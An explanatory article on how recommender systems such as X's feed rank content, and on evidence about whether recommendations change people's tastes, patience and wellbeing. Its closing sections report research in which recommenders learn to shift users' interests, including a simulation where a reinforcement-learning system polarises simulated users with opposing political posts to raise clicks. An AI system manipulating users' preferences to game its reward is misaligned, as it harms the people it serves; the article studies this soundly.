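# Personalised media recommendations and their effects on preferences and wellbeing

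## How does a feed or playlist decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. Such systems choose the next video on YouTube and TikTok, the rows of films on Netflix's home page, the songs in an automatic playlist and the posts in most social media feeds. They exist because a catalogue may hold millions or billions of items, while a phone screen can show only a handful. Personalisation means using data about a user to fit the selection to them, and it is older than the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked people questions about themselves, sorted them into "stereotypes" and suggested books to match. Current systems seldom ask questions and rely mostly on behaviour, such as what a person played, skipped, finished or shared with a friend.

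A careful prediction about one person and one item takes too much computing time to repeat for every item each time somebody opens an app, so large recommenders work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial systems, describes the usual order. A fast search first cuts billions of items down to a small set of candidates, a slower and more accurate model then scores them, and a last step adjusts the list for aims such as variety and revenue. The "For You" feed of X (formerly Twitter) is unusually well documented. The company publishes much of the code, with a description detailed enough to follow one request from start to finish (X, 2026).

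### Gathering candidates

When a user opens the feed, X's software fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search across everyone else's posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2025 version of the code collects about 1,700 posts. For the 2023 version, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports about 1,500, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows.

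Finding good posts by strangers is harder. X's model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns every post into another list of the same length. X then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to measure how well they match. The best matches become candidates. Most services now combine two older ideas, which explain where such matches come from.

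Collaborative filtering relies on the behaviour of other users, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. If Ana and Ben play the same forty songs, and Ben also plays a forty-first that Ana has never heard, the system suggests that song to Ana. It needs no information about how the song sounds. The music service Last.fm built its stations this way, by comparing each listener's habits with everyone else's. The method works poorly when there is no behaviour to compare, which engineers call the cold-start problem. This happens with a listener who joined today or a song that nobody has played yet.

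Content-based filtering selects items by their properties. Pandora, an early online radio service, used a catalogue that described songs by some 450 attributes. A listener named a song or an artist, and the station played music with similar attributes. A "dislike" reduced the influence of the rejected song's attributes. A content-based system can recommend a new song on its first day because it needs only the song's description, but it tends to recommend music similar to what the listener started with.

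Before scoring posts, X's software removes duplicates, posts that are too old or that the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted accounts, and posts with words the user has muted.

### Predicting responses and adding them up

The ranking model now estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to respond in each of fifteen ways. In X's description, these include liking, replying, reposting, sharing, opening a photo, lingering on the post (which engineers call "dwell") and following the author, as well as pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. A music service would predict different responses, such as skips and saves, in the same way. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common design, in which one model has a shared body and a separate output for each kind of response.

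X's ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the company's language model, Grok. The 2023 ranker used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post. The 2026 version drops features that engineers designed by hand and learns from the sequence of each user's past actions. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has taken a similar approach.

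Fifteen probabilities do not make an order, so the software has to boil them down to one number per post. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Welcome responses have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post that is likely to provoke them sinks.

To see what the weights do, suppose a video service ranks two videos by the formula 1 × P(like) + 2 × P(finish) + 10 × P(share), where P is the predicted probability of each response.

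| | P(like) | P(finish) | P(share) | Score, share weight 10 | Score, share weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Video 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.40 | 1.10 |

With the original weights, video 1 gets 0.10 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.30 and video 2 gets 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.40, so video 2 goes first. If someone at the company decides to halve the weight on sharing, video 1 goes first by 1.20 to 1.10, even though the videos, the viewer and the predictions haven't changed.

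Li and Gao make the same distinction about X. They describe predicting users' reactions as a forecasting task and setting the worth of each reaction as "a judgment made by the platform". In 2023, X weighted a predicted reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Ranking items by how much engagement (clicks, watch time, likes, shares and other measurable use) they are likely to produce is called engagement optimisation. Whether it gives people what they would want on reflection is contested.

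Weights are easy to misread because each one multiplies the probability that a user will take an action. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the August release, highlighted that copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of liking it. But copying a link is presumably much rarer than liking. If a user is 40 times likelier to like a post than to copy its link, the two actions add the same amount to its score.

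Platforms also adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed of the 2023 release, and X had already revised its file once by then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each new version of the code, counted four changes to the "not interested" weight between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. A like had a weight of 0.708. This is one person's reading, but it fits the pattern of frequent changes.

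Still, changing the weights often has little effect on the order of posts. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation and tried 2,083 sets of weights. With 1,489 of them, the order stayed close to the original, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order). The August 2026 weights gave a correlation of 0.995. The order probably changes little because a post predicted to attract replies is usually predicted to attract likes as well, so most sets of weights favour the same posts. The two invented videos in the table change places because viewers are more likely to finish one and more likely to share the other.

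The score does not fully determine what a user sees. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen, and separately adjusts the scores of posts by accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts posts by score, takes the top of the list, runs a final check for spam and violent material, and blends in advertisements. Companies also choose to favour certain kinds of posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X decided in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other. Online shops work in much the same way. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that starts from a weighted sum, with filtering, supply mixing, diversity and position rules also helping to settle the final list.

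Outsiders can check only part of how X's feed ranks posts. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the public release lacks. In other places the logic is public but the number in use is not. For example, the code multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 by default, but X can override that figure without publishing the change. The August 2026 release also included the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Even so, nobody outside the company can confirm that X runs the published code.

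### Signals and the feedback loop

Once the feed is on the screen, the service logs what the user does with it. These actions go into the user's history and can affect the next request, but the model changes only when engineers retrain it on the accumulated responses of all users.

Most of the log consists of implicit signals, such as watching to the end or pausing on a photo, which the company takes as signs of interest though the user stated none. Explicit signals are things the user says on purpose, such as answering a survey or pressing "not interested". A like falls in between, since people press it deliberately but may only be greeting a friend. Implicit signals are much more plentiful, because every play produces some and few people bother with surveys, but their meaning is less certain. A person may watch a video to the end because it delights them, because it horrifies them, or because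 their phone is out of reach. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, treats each product review as an implicit signal but concedes that a review "does not prove that a product was purchased or liked". Some services also infer the user's mood from implicit signals.

More fundamentally, the log records responses only to what the system has shown. If a listener's playlists have never included jazz, the log can't show whether they would dislike it or love it. The model can predict their interest from similar listeners, but a low prediction keeps jazz off the playlist, so the system collects no evidence that could correct it.

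An item's position also affects how users respond to the items they do see. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Ranking Effect* with 585 American adults who had used Reddit, a discussion site. Each participant looked at screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, ten posts at a time, and picked one to three that they would like to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so each post appeared at the top for some people and near the bottom for others. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%. (If one person in four would pick a post at the top, odds 40% lower mean about one in six.) Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice, and their ratings of a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not vary significantly with its position. The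 study used static screenshots, and the size of the effect may well differ in a live feed on a phone. Still, a model trained on clicks without a correction for position will underestimate the appeal of posts shown lower down and rank them low again.

A recommender creates a feedback loop in which its ranking shapes people's responses, and those responses train the next ranking. Engineers can weaken this loop by recording each item's position and allowing for it in training, or by deliberately showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain. According to Antipov, X's August 2026 code includes a bonus for new authors, which gives unfamiliar accounts a chance to collect responses.

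### How researchers measure effects on people

*The Ranking Effect* randomly assigned the order each participant saw, so the difference can be attributed to position. Comparing heavy and light users of a feed would not show causation, because people who scroll for hours may already differ from those who don't. For example, loneliness could lead to scrolling as easily as result from it.

Experiments measure different effects depending on what the comparison group gets. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to compare a personalised feed with an unpersonalised one on the same service, such as a feed that lists posts from followed accounts in order of time. Paying people to leave the service measures the overall effect of using it, which includes the effects of ranking, friends, news, advertising and lost sleep. Removing only one kind of post measures the effect of that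 content. People often confuse these effects in public debate, but a study of quitting an app provides little evidence about the effect of its ranking formula.

Wellbeing covers how people feel and how they judge their lives. Researchers usually measure it with surveys that ask about recent emotions or ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Some use questionnaires on symptoms of depression or anxiety. Because the scales differ, studies often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. If life satisfaction averages 7 with an SD of 2, an experiment that raises the average by 0.2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to the 69th.

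Psychologists commonly call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are rules of thumb, and an effect of 0.1 SD across a hundred million users may matter more than one of 0.5 SD in a few dozen volunteers for a week. The margin of error also matters. An estimate of 0.05 SD with a range from −0.02 to 0.12 is consistent with no effect or a modest benefit, and is good evidence against a large average harm. Some users could still have been harmed, because an average near zero can combine people who gained with people who lost.

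## Do recommendations change what people like?

Suppose a music service starts adding jazz to the playlists of a listener who has never played any, and three months later she plays it every day. Her behaviour has changed, but no one can tell from the service's log whether her taste has, because at least four different processes would leave the same record.

A listener who starts playing jazz after an app recommends it may have been someone who would enjoy it all along, without knowing it. Economists call finding out by experience that one likes something preference discovery. Or jazz may have bored her at first and grown on her with repeated listening. This acquired taste counts as a preference shift because the recommender helped to cause it. She may instead have formed a habit, where the playlist starts when she gets into the car and she enjoys it no more than the talk radio it replaced.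 Or she may play whatever the app puts first, which is now jazz.

Taking the jazz away again would help to tell these explanations apart. If she was only choosing what came first, she would stop listening to it at once. Position alone can affect choices a good deal, as Chan and colleagues found with Reddit posts. If jazz had become a habit, she would take longer to stop but wouldn't miss the music. If she really likes jazz, we would expect her to look for it elsewhere. It is harder to establish whether she discovered that taste or acquired it, because that depends on how she would have responded to jazz before the service played her any.

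Listeners' own accounts also leave open whether recommendations change what people like. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience*, interviewed 14 people about music recommendations. One had never liked electronic dance music until algorithms offered a range of tracks, and then began to notice differences within the genre. "In the end, I started listening to it more often," the listener said. Repeated listening may have taught this person to enjoy the genre, or the person may always have liked one kind of electronic dance music without having heard it before.

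A change in behaviour can outlast a recommendation without reflecting a change in taste. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which people who had switched personalisation off for four weeks still used the app less afterwards. A broken habit would be enough to explain this. In other cases, the software may have changed rather than the person. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that sent users sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing, and found that late-night use rose instead. The researchers point out that a recommender keeps learning from the behaviour such a campaign produces, so what it shows people can change even if their tastes have not. Similarly, people who follow new accounts during a trial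 may keep seeing those accounts' posts after it ends.

A recommendation can also persuade someone to try something without changing their taste. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by university researchers. The experiment randomised which films the site recommended to each user, and asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations increased viewing, and the films' greater visibility explained only part of the increase. Recommendations also changed what users expected of a film and made them less uncertain about it. A viewer who watches more Korean thrillers after seeing them recommended may have the same taste as before, but better information about which films would satisfy it.

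### How people learn their own tastes

If people have to discover what they like, it matters which experiences they get and in what combinations. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each item has a true value to a person, who doesn't know it and has to estimate it from experience. The items often arrive together, as songs do in a playlist, and the person feels only the total:

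Enjoyment = baseline + Σ (amount of item × true value of item) + chance

The person then compares this enjoyment with what they expected. The model's term for the difference is the consumption surprise, and the person uses it to revise their opinion of every item:

New estimate = old estimate + share × surprise

The shares differ from item to item, can be negative, and depend on which items the person has encountered together before. Let Z be a matrix that records how often each item has appeared and how often each pair has appeared together, and let W be its inverse. For a new experience x, the shares are Wx / (1 + x′Wx), which is also the formula for updating a regression with a new observation.

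One of the paper's examples links four items in a chain. Suppose they are songs, and a listener has heard A, B, C and D once each alone, and also A with B, B with C, and C with D. She now hears A alone again and enjoys it one point more than she expected. The formula raises her estimate of A by 0.38 and lowers her estimate of B by 0.15, although she hasn't just heard B. If A is better than she thought, it deserved more of the credit for the time she heard A and B together, and B deserved less. The revision continues down the chain, raising her estimate of C by 0.06 and lowering her estimate of D by 0.03.

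People learn nothing from some combinations. Suppose a viewer overrates crime stories by one point and underrates documentaries by one point. A series that mixes the two equally will, on average, be as good as the viewer expects, so neither opinion changes. If the series contains slightly more documentary than crime, it will be better than expected, but the viewer may credit both genres and overrate crime stories even more. Della Lena and colleagues show that people learn fastest when they meet each item separately and equally often.

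A service would need to know a listener's mistaken beliefs to exploit them this precisely. Without that knowledge, it can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she hears most. The model measures how unevenly the evidence is spread by dividing the largest eigenvalue of Z by the smallest, which roughly compares the combination she has the most evidence about with the one she has the least evidence about. For the four songs, the ratio is 4.4. A playlist weighted towards B and C, the songs that have most often come with others, raises it to 5.4. A playlist that breaks up the familiar pairings, with more of B and D and less of A and C, cuts it to 2.8. The ideal version of that second playlist contains negative amounts of some songs, which no service can play, so a real one could only give more room to songs that have seldom appeared with the others.

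In the model, a monopolist does not know its customers' tastes and must keep to one policy. If it expects customers to be disappointed by what they try, it does best by repeating popular combinations. If it expects them to be pleasantly surprised, it does best by breaking up those combinations.

In this model, people's true tastes never change, but their estimates of those tastes do. Their choices would therefore shift over time and could even look inconsistent, which an outside observer might attribute to a recommender changing what they like. The model is a useful warning about how to interpret behavioural data, but it is an idealised description of real listeners because it assumes that they remember everything they have heard and weigh it as a regression would. It also excludes acquired tastes, because it treats true tastes as fixed. Separate research uses models in which tastes do change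 to study whether a recommender could learn to cause those changes.

### Star ratings and the price of a song

The earliest experiments changed the recommendation but not the item. MovieLens predicts how many stars a user will give each film. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens users to re-rate films and showed altered predictions beside some of them. Users tended to move their ratings towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate.

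These people had already seen and rated the films, so the altered prediction gave them little new information. The most likely explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. This effect on judgement is momentary. A person who gives a film four stars instead of three because the system predicted four has not necessarily come to enjoy it more, and may well go back to three when no prediction is shown. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

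But even a momentary effect can do lasting damage to the data. If users shift their ratings towards the predictions they see, the system will look more accurate than it is. Someone who raises a film's predicted score could also expect some users to rate it higher as a result.

Recommendations might affect people's ratings but not what they will pay, because ratings cost nothing to give. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied anchoring by recommenders in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), then tested it with prices in three controlled experiments on digital songs, published as *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). In the first experiment, participants said how much they would pay for each song. Beside some songs they saw a rating of one to five stars, which they believed a recommender had worked out from their own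 past preferences, but which the researchers had assigned at random.

Each extra star raised the price people would pay by 12% to 17% on average, according to the researchers' account, which Low (2018) reposted. Someone who would pay $1.00 for a song with three stars would pay around $1.15 for the same song with four. The university's Carlson School puts the figure at 10% to 15%. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for participants' musical preferences and demographics.

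Participants in the first experiment could listen to samples if they were unsure about a song, and the team found that recommendations changed what they would pay even for songs they had just heard. Participants thought the stars summarised what a well-informed system knew about them, so it was reasonable to give the stars some weight when deciding whether to buy an unfamiliar song. But after listening, they had direct evidence of how much they liked the music. People seem unsure enough about their own enjoyment, or at least about what it is worth in dollars, for a made-up number to influence them.

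This result does not establish that people's preferences changed. The researchers measured what people were willing to pay for a song soon after seeing its star rating, not whether they liked it more a month later. The effect could become lasting indirectly if people buy songs with inflated ratings, play them more because they own them and grow fond of them, but these experiments did not test that.

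### A month of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, ran a twelve-week study, long enough to see whether an effect would fade. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who listened to plenty of music but did not know electronic music well. Participants listened as usual for the first four weeks, heard a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday for the next four, and heard no mixes for the last four.

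Half of the participants got a different genre in every session, while the other half got only trance, a fast and energetic style. At six points in the study, everyone filled in a questionnaire with two main measures. The first, openness, was a score from 0 to 5 based on whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. The second was an implicit association test, in which people sort pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of electronic genres as fast as they can. People who sort faster when genre names are paired with pleasant words get a positive score, and zero is neutral. The researchers analysed the answers of the 94 people who took part regularly.

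Openness had risen by a statistically significant amount by the end of the month of listening, but four weeks later the increase was no longer significant. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that openness responds to exposure but that the effect "decays rapidly" once the recommendations stop. Scores had little room to rise in any case, since the typical participant started at 4 out of 5.

Implicit associations moved towards neutral, from a median of 0.07 before the sessions to 0.02 at the end of the study. The result was borderline, and the change was small compared with the variation between individuals (standard deviation 0.42). The test is also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.34 between people's first and last scores, so many people who started with a strong positive or negative score would have scored nearer the middle the second time even if they had heard no music.

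The study tested whether variety matters and found no evidence that it affects openness or implicit associations. In their summary, the researchers write that diversity plays a role in increasing openness, but their own comparison of the groups at the end showed no significant difference in either measure. Variety did affect curiosity. After each session, people could open a playlist of the full tracks without being paid to, and the varied group did so more often, with a median of 15 times per session against 9 in the trance group. They sometimes did so even after sessions most of them had disliked.

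Variety also affected what people believed about the genre. In a survey at the end, participants rated how much they agreed that electronic music is a varied genre, both now and, from memory, before the study. On a five-point scale, the varied group went from 3.0 to 4.2 and the trance group from 3.2 to 3.9. At the start, 79% of the varied group rejected the idea that electronic music makes much use of acoustic instruments, but by the end only about half did. These people had learned something about the music, which is closer to preference discovery than to a change of taste, and this knowledge may well last longer than a temporary willingness to listen.

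The bigger weakness is that everyone in the study heard electronic music. Without a group that heard something else, or nothing, the researchers can't separate the effect of the sessions from the effects of answering the same questions six times or guessing what the study was about. The study also ran from May to July, when southern Europeans may hear a fair amount of dance music anyway. The evidence fits a temporary rise in openness but doesn't establish a lasting change in preferences.

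Exposure alone may also be a weak way to change people's tastes. Moribe and Ushiama (2026), in *Beyond Serendipity*, argue that people need help to appreciate unfamiliar music, and had 14 participants swap songs with a chatbot. Participants felt that their interests had broadened more when the chatbot had tastes similar to their own (5.2 on average) than when it had no stated tastes (4.4). A chatbot with very different tastes did no better on average than the one with no stated tastes, though a few people strongly preferred it. The researchers measured only what participants said after the chats, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

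### Patience

Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) report in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* that personalised short-video feeds make young men less patient. Patience, which economists also call time preference, is how much a person values something later compared with something now. It affects saving, studying and health, so changing it could do more harm than changing musical taste.

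Researchers ran two kinds of experiment with students at Chinese universities. In the laboratory, where the planned sample was around 300, half of the participants switched off algorithmic recommendations in their short-video apps. Everyone then browsed for a fixed time and answered questions about time preference. In the field, where the planned sample was around 200, a third of the participants kept recommendations off for four weeks. These students completed weekly surveys and did standard tasks in which a person divides money between an earlier and a later date and earns more by waiting.

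Switching recommendations off made people more patient, and the effect was concentrated in men. Li reports no significant change for women in *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, a seminar summary. Li also explains that recommendations could plausibly have affected patience in either direction. A feed that supplies one enjoyable video after another removes the effort of searching, which might make people less used to waiting. But it might also improve their mood, and a good mood can make people more patient. The team attributes the difference between the sexes to what they watch, particularly men's preference for highly stimulating videos.

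If this result holds up, it will be the best evidence so far that a recommender can change a basic preference that applies well beyond the app. But neither summary gives the size of the effect. The field experiment planned for about 65 people with recommendations off, so if half were men, the four-week result for men is based on about thirty people in that group. Finding a significant change in men but not in women also does not by itself show that the effect differs between them, because the estimate for women may just be less precise.

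The researchers registered the study in May 2025, two years after it ended, so the registration can't show that they had planned to compare men and women before they saw the data. Li's CV (2024) lists talks titled "Algorithmic Recommendations Change Guys' Patience but Not Gals'" from 2022, months before the experiments ended. Data collected after those talks could have been a fresh test of that claim, but the summaries don't report early and late results separately. As of May 2024 the study was still a working paper.

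The laboratory experiment measured patience straight after browsing, so the result may reflect a passing mood. The field experiment is more informative because the change had weeks to develop, but it compared people whose recommendations were still off with people who had them on. The difference would show a lasting shift in preferences only if it persisted after both groups returned to the same feed, and the registered design includes no follow-up to test this. How much of the effect comes from personalisation itself is also unclear. If the men who switched it off watched less, or watched calmer videos, cutting viewing time or stimulating content without turning off personalisation might have increased their patience as much.

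### Which changes are objectionable?

People welcome some changes in their preferences. They take music courses and ask friends for book recommendations partly to develop new tastes. A rule that recommenders must not change people's tastes would forbid welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. It would also be impossible to follow, because any selection of songs exposes people to some music rather than other music.

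Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose judging a change in someone's preferences by what that person thinks of it. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a trashy film or dislike exercise, and wish they didn't. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and feels left out of a whole cuisine. A recommender that helped this person like mushrooms would benefit them by changing their preferences.

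By this standard, the facts about cause and effect aren't enough. Other researchers have suggested penalising a recommender for any shift that would not have occurred with random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores whether the user wanted the shift. If our jazz listener had always hoped to develop a taste for jazz, a random playlist would be a strange benchmark, because it would probably have left her taste unchanged.

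People care about how their preferences change, as well as what they change to. A student may be glad to have become more interested in politics through reading and arguing, but resent it if a feed caused the change because the company found that angry users stay longer. Ashton and Franklin call such wishes preference-change preferences. They see self-development as a change that a person chooses, and manipulation as a change that an outsider deliberately causes without the person's permission. On their view, a feed can manipulate users who know exactly how it works, so publishing the ranking code would not rule out manipulation.

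They suggest that a service should ideally predict how a recommendation might change a user and get their consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence before they buy a ticket. The experiments above suggest this is a long way off. Researchers with control groups and questionnaires struggle to establish whether a month of listening changed anybody's taste, and the service would have to predict the change for one person in advance. A more modest version looks feasible now, in which the service tells a user that it has inferred a love of 1970s musicals and asks whether that is right and whether they want it to continue.

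A recommender might also shape meta-preferences, an objection Ashton and Franklin raise themselves. It could first change what users want to want, and then change their tastes with their full approval. They concede that respecting meta-preferences might not make manipulation impossible. It may make manipulation harder, since they describe meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch, but it may take something like a chronic illness to change their wish to be healthy. Meta-preferences can still change, though, and a feed that someone opens every day for ten years has more opportunities to change them than a restaurant they walk past. Ashton and Franklin say it is an open question how easily a recommender could do this.

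Every change could be judged by the meta-preferences a person had before they started using the service. This would prevent a service from justifying its effects on people by changing their meta-preferences so that they approve. But it would also rule out anything the person's younger self would have rejected, including things they later came to value for good reasons. Asking people whether they approve of the change in their meta-preferences doesn't help much either, since the service may have influenced that approval too. For example, a young man whose feed has made him less patient may also care less about how his impatience will affect him in ten years' time, so if the service asks whether he minds the change, he may sincerely answer that he doesn't.

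## Why might a recommender learn to change its users?

A recommender can change what people like without anyone at the company intending it. Showing people more of what they click may strengthen the interests that led them to click. Training the system to maximise clicks over weeks, rather than on the next screen, also creates an incentive to change users, because people who are easier to satisfy will click more. An incentive here means only that changing users would raise the system's score. The system can learn to do this by trial and error, without any concept of a preference.

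### How following clicks can amplify an interest

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe this feedback with a rule borrowed from research on opinions. The rule assumes that people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Each showing changes a user's preferences in two steps:

p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ηₜ (pₜ · qₜ) qₜ

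pₜ₊₁ = p̃ₜ₊₁ / ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖

The subscript t counts the showings. The list of numbers pₜ describes the user's preferences at that point, with one number for each attribute, such as a genre or a theme. The list qₜ describes the item shown in the same way. The user's affinity for the item is pₜ · qₜ, the same calculation X uses to measure how well a post matches a user. It is positive if they like the item and negative if they don't. The step size ηₜ sets how strongly one showing affects the user. The first line gives a provisional result, p̃ₜ₊₁, and the second divides it by its length, ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖. This keeps the length of the preference list at 1, so only the balance between attributes matters.

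Suppose the attributes are jazz and folk, and a listener starts at (0.20, 0.98), which means she loves folk and mildly likes jazz. The service repeatedly plays her pure jazz, (1, 0), and her preferences update with a step size of 0.5. Her affinity for jazz is 0.20, so the first update adds 0.10 to her jazz score, and rescaling gives (0.29, 0.96). After five plays her affinity for jazz is 0.84, and after ten it is above 0.99. If her affinity for jazz had started at −0.20, ten plays would have taken it below −0.99.

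Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a service keeps showing any one item q, the user's preferences settle at q if their initial affinity for it was positive, and at −q, the exact opposite, if it was negative. If the initial affinity was exactly zero, the user's preferences don't change. Letting the step size shrink over time, as it might for people whose tastes become more settled, slows the process but does not change where it ends.

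In this model, a system can easily get high ratings by finding any item the user mildly likes and repeating it. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work showing that the same rule for how preferences change splits a population into two opposed camps even without personalisation, when everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. They also show that a service could choose a mix of items that keeps a user's preferences roughly where they began, provided that its catalogue is varied enough and it can work out what those preferences were.

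The rule doesn't account for boredom. Dean and Morgenstern note evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content, which would weaken or reverse the feedback. A listener who has just heard ten jazz tracks in a row may well want something else.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such feedback makes a user's interests extreme. They call an interest degenerate if it keeps reaching points further from where it started, so that the person becomes extremely keen on an item or extremely averse to it. If a service shows an item repeatedly, this happens under mild conditions. Roughly, there must be a level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising the interest, and below which another showing always has a chance of lowering it. For the interest to stay extreme rather than swing back, showings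 must also push it further towards the extreme on average.

In one simulation, a user saw 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item shifted the user's interest in it slightly, and seeing it without clicking shifted that interest the other way. Random recommendations changed interests slowly. Two standard learning algorithms, which balance successful items against untried ones, changed them faster. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests changed them fastest, so better predictions sped up the change. Every system except the random one soon narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to five items.

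Jiang and colleagues recommend continual exploration and a steady supply of new items. When the pool of items grew at a steady rate, both learning algorithms stopped driving interests to extremes. But adding a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge made it drive interests to extremes faster, because the randomness helped uncover the items that reinforced interest most quickly. Real services constantly add new songs and videos, so a fixed list of 100 items exaggerates the danger for individual items. It may represent genres and topics more accurately, since a service can repeat these indefinitely with new examples.

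The system that changed users' interests fastest ignored their current interests and chose the items whose appeal changed most with each click. According to Jiang and colleagues, it also maximised clicks over the long run. A system could learn this strategy if engineers scored it on long-run clicks.

### When a longer horizon favours changing the user

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. For a recommender, the action is a recommendation and the reward is usually some form of engagement. The horizon is how far into the future the total extends.

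Suppose a service can show a user either of two topics. The user clicks on topic A with probability 0.5 every time. They click on topic B with probability 0.3 at first, but each showing raises that probability by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.8. The table gives the expected number of clicks if the service always shows the same topic.

| | 1 showing | 3 showings | 5 showings | 10 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
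| Always A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Always B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Topics A and B get the same total number of clicks over five showings. A system that plans for fewer showings than that picks A, while one that plans for more picks B, which gets fewer clicks at first but more later. The user, the topics and the definition of success are the same for both systems.

Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor for each step of delay. If the service in the example continues indefinitely, B gives the higher total reward once this factor exceeds about 0.71. The speed at which tastes change also matters. If each showing of B added only 0.02, the topics would not tie until the twenty-first showing. A system would therefore gain from changing tastes that take months to form only if it looked months ahead.

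The arithmetic doesn't measure whether B is good for the user, who may have discovered a love of documentaries or picked up a habit they would rather not have. The system also has to try B several times to learn that its appeal grows.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call the harmful version user tampering. It is learnable if a system's recommendations can affect people's interests and doing so would raise the system's reward. The system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have made after training in a world where recommendations did not affect people's interests. By this test, a service that follows clicks and happens to amplify a taste for jazz is not tampering, since it would have recommended jazz anyway.

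Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, to test whether a recommender would learn to tamper with its users. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post each time. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other kinds. Based on earlier studies of social media, the researchers assumed that seeing posts from the other side makes partisans more partisan, and so more likely to click posts from their own side.

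The system learned a strategy with three phases. It showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked but which made them more left-wing. It then showed left-wing posts until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The posts could not polarise the centrist user, so the system showed them posts that matched their existing interests. It used the same strategy with simulated users that were not part of its training.

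A much simpler system earned a similar reward. It chose posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. So the manipulation gained the operator very little, yet the recommender kept learning it in repeated training runs. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstract, and its result depends on the polarisation they built in. The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not how common or strong these effects are among real people.

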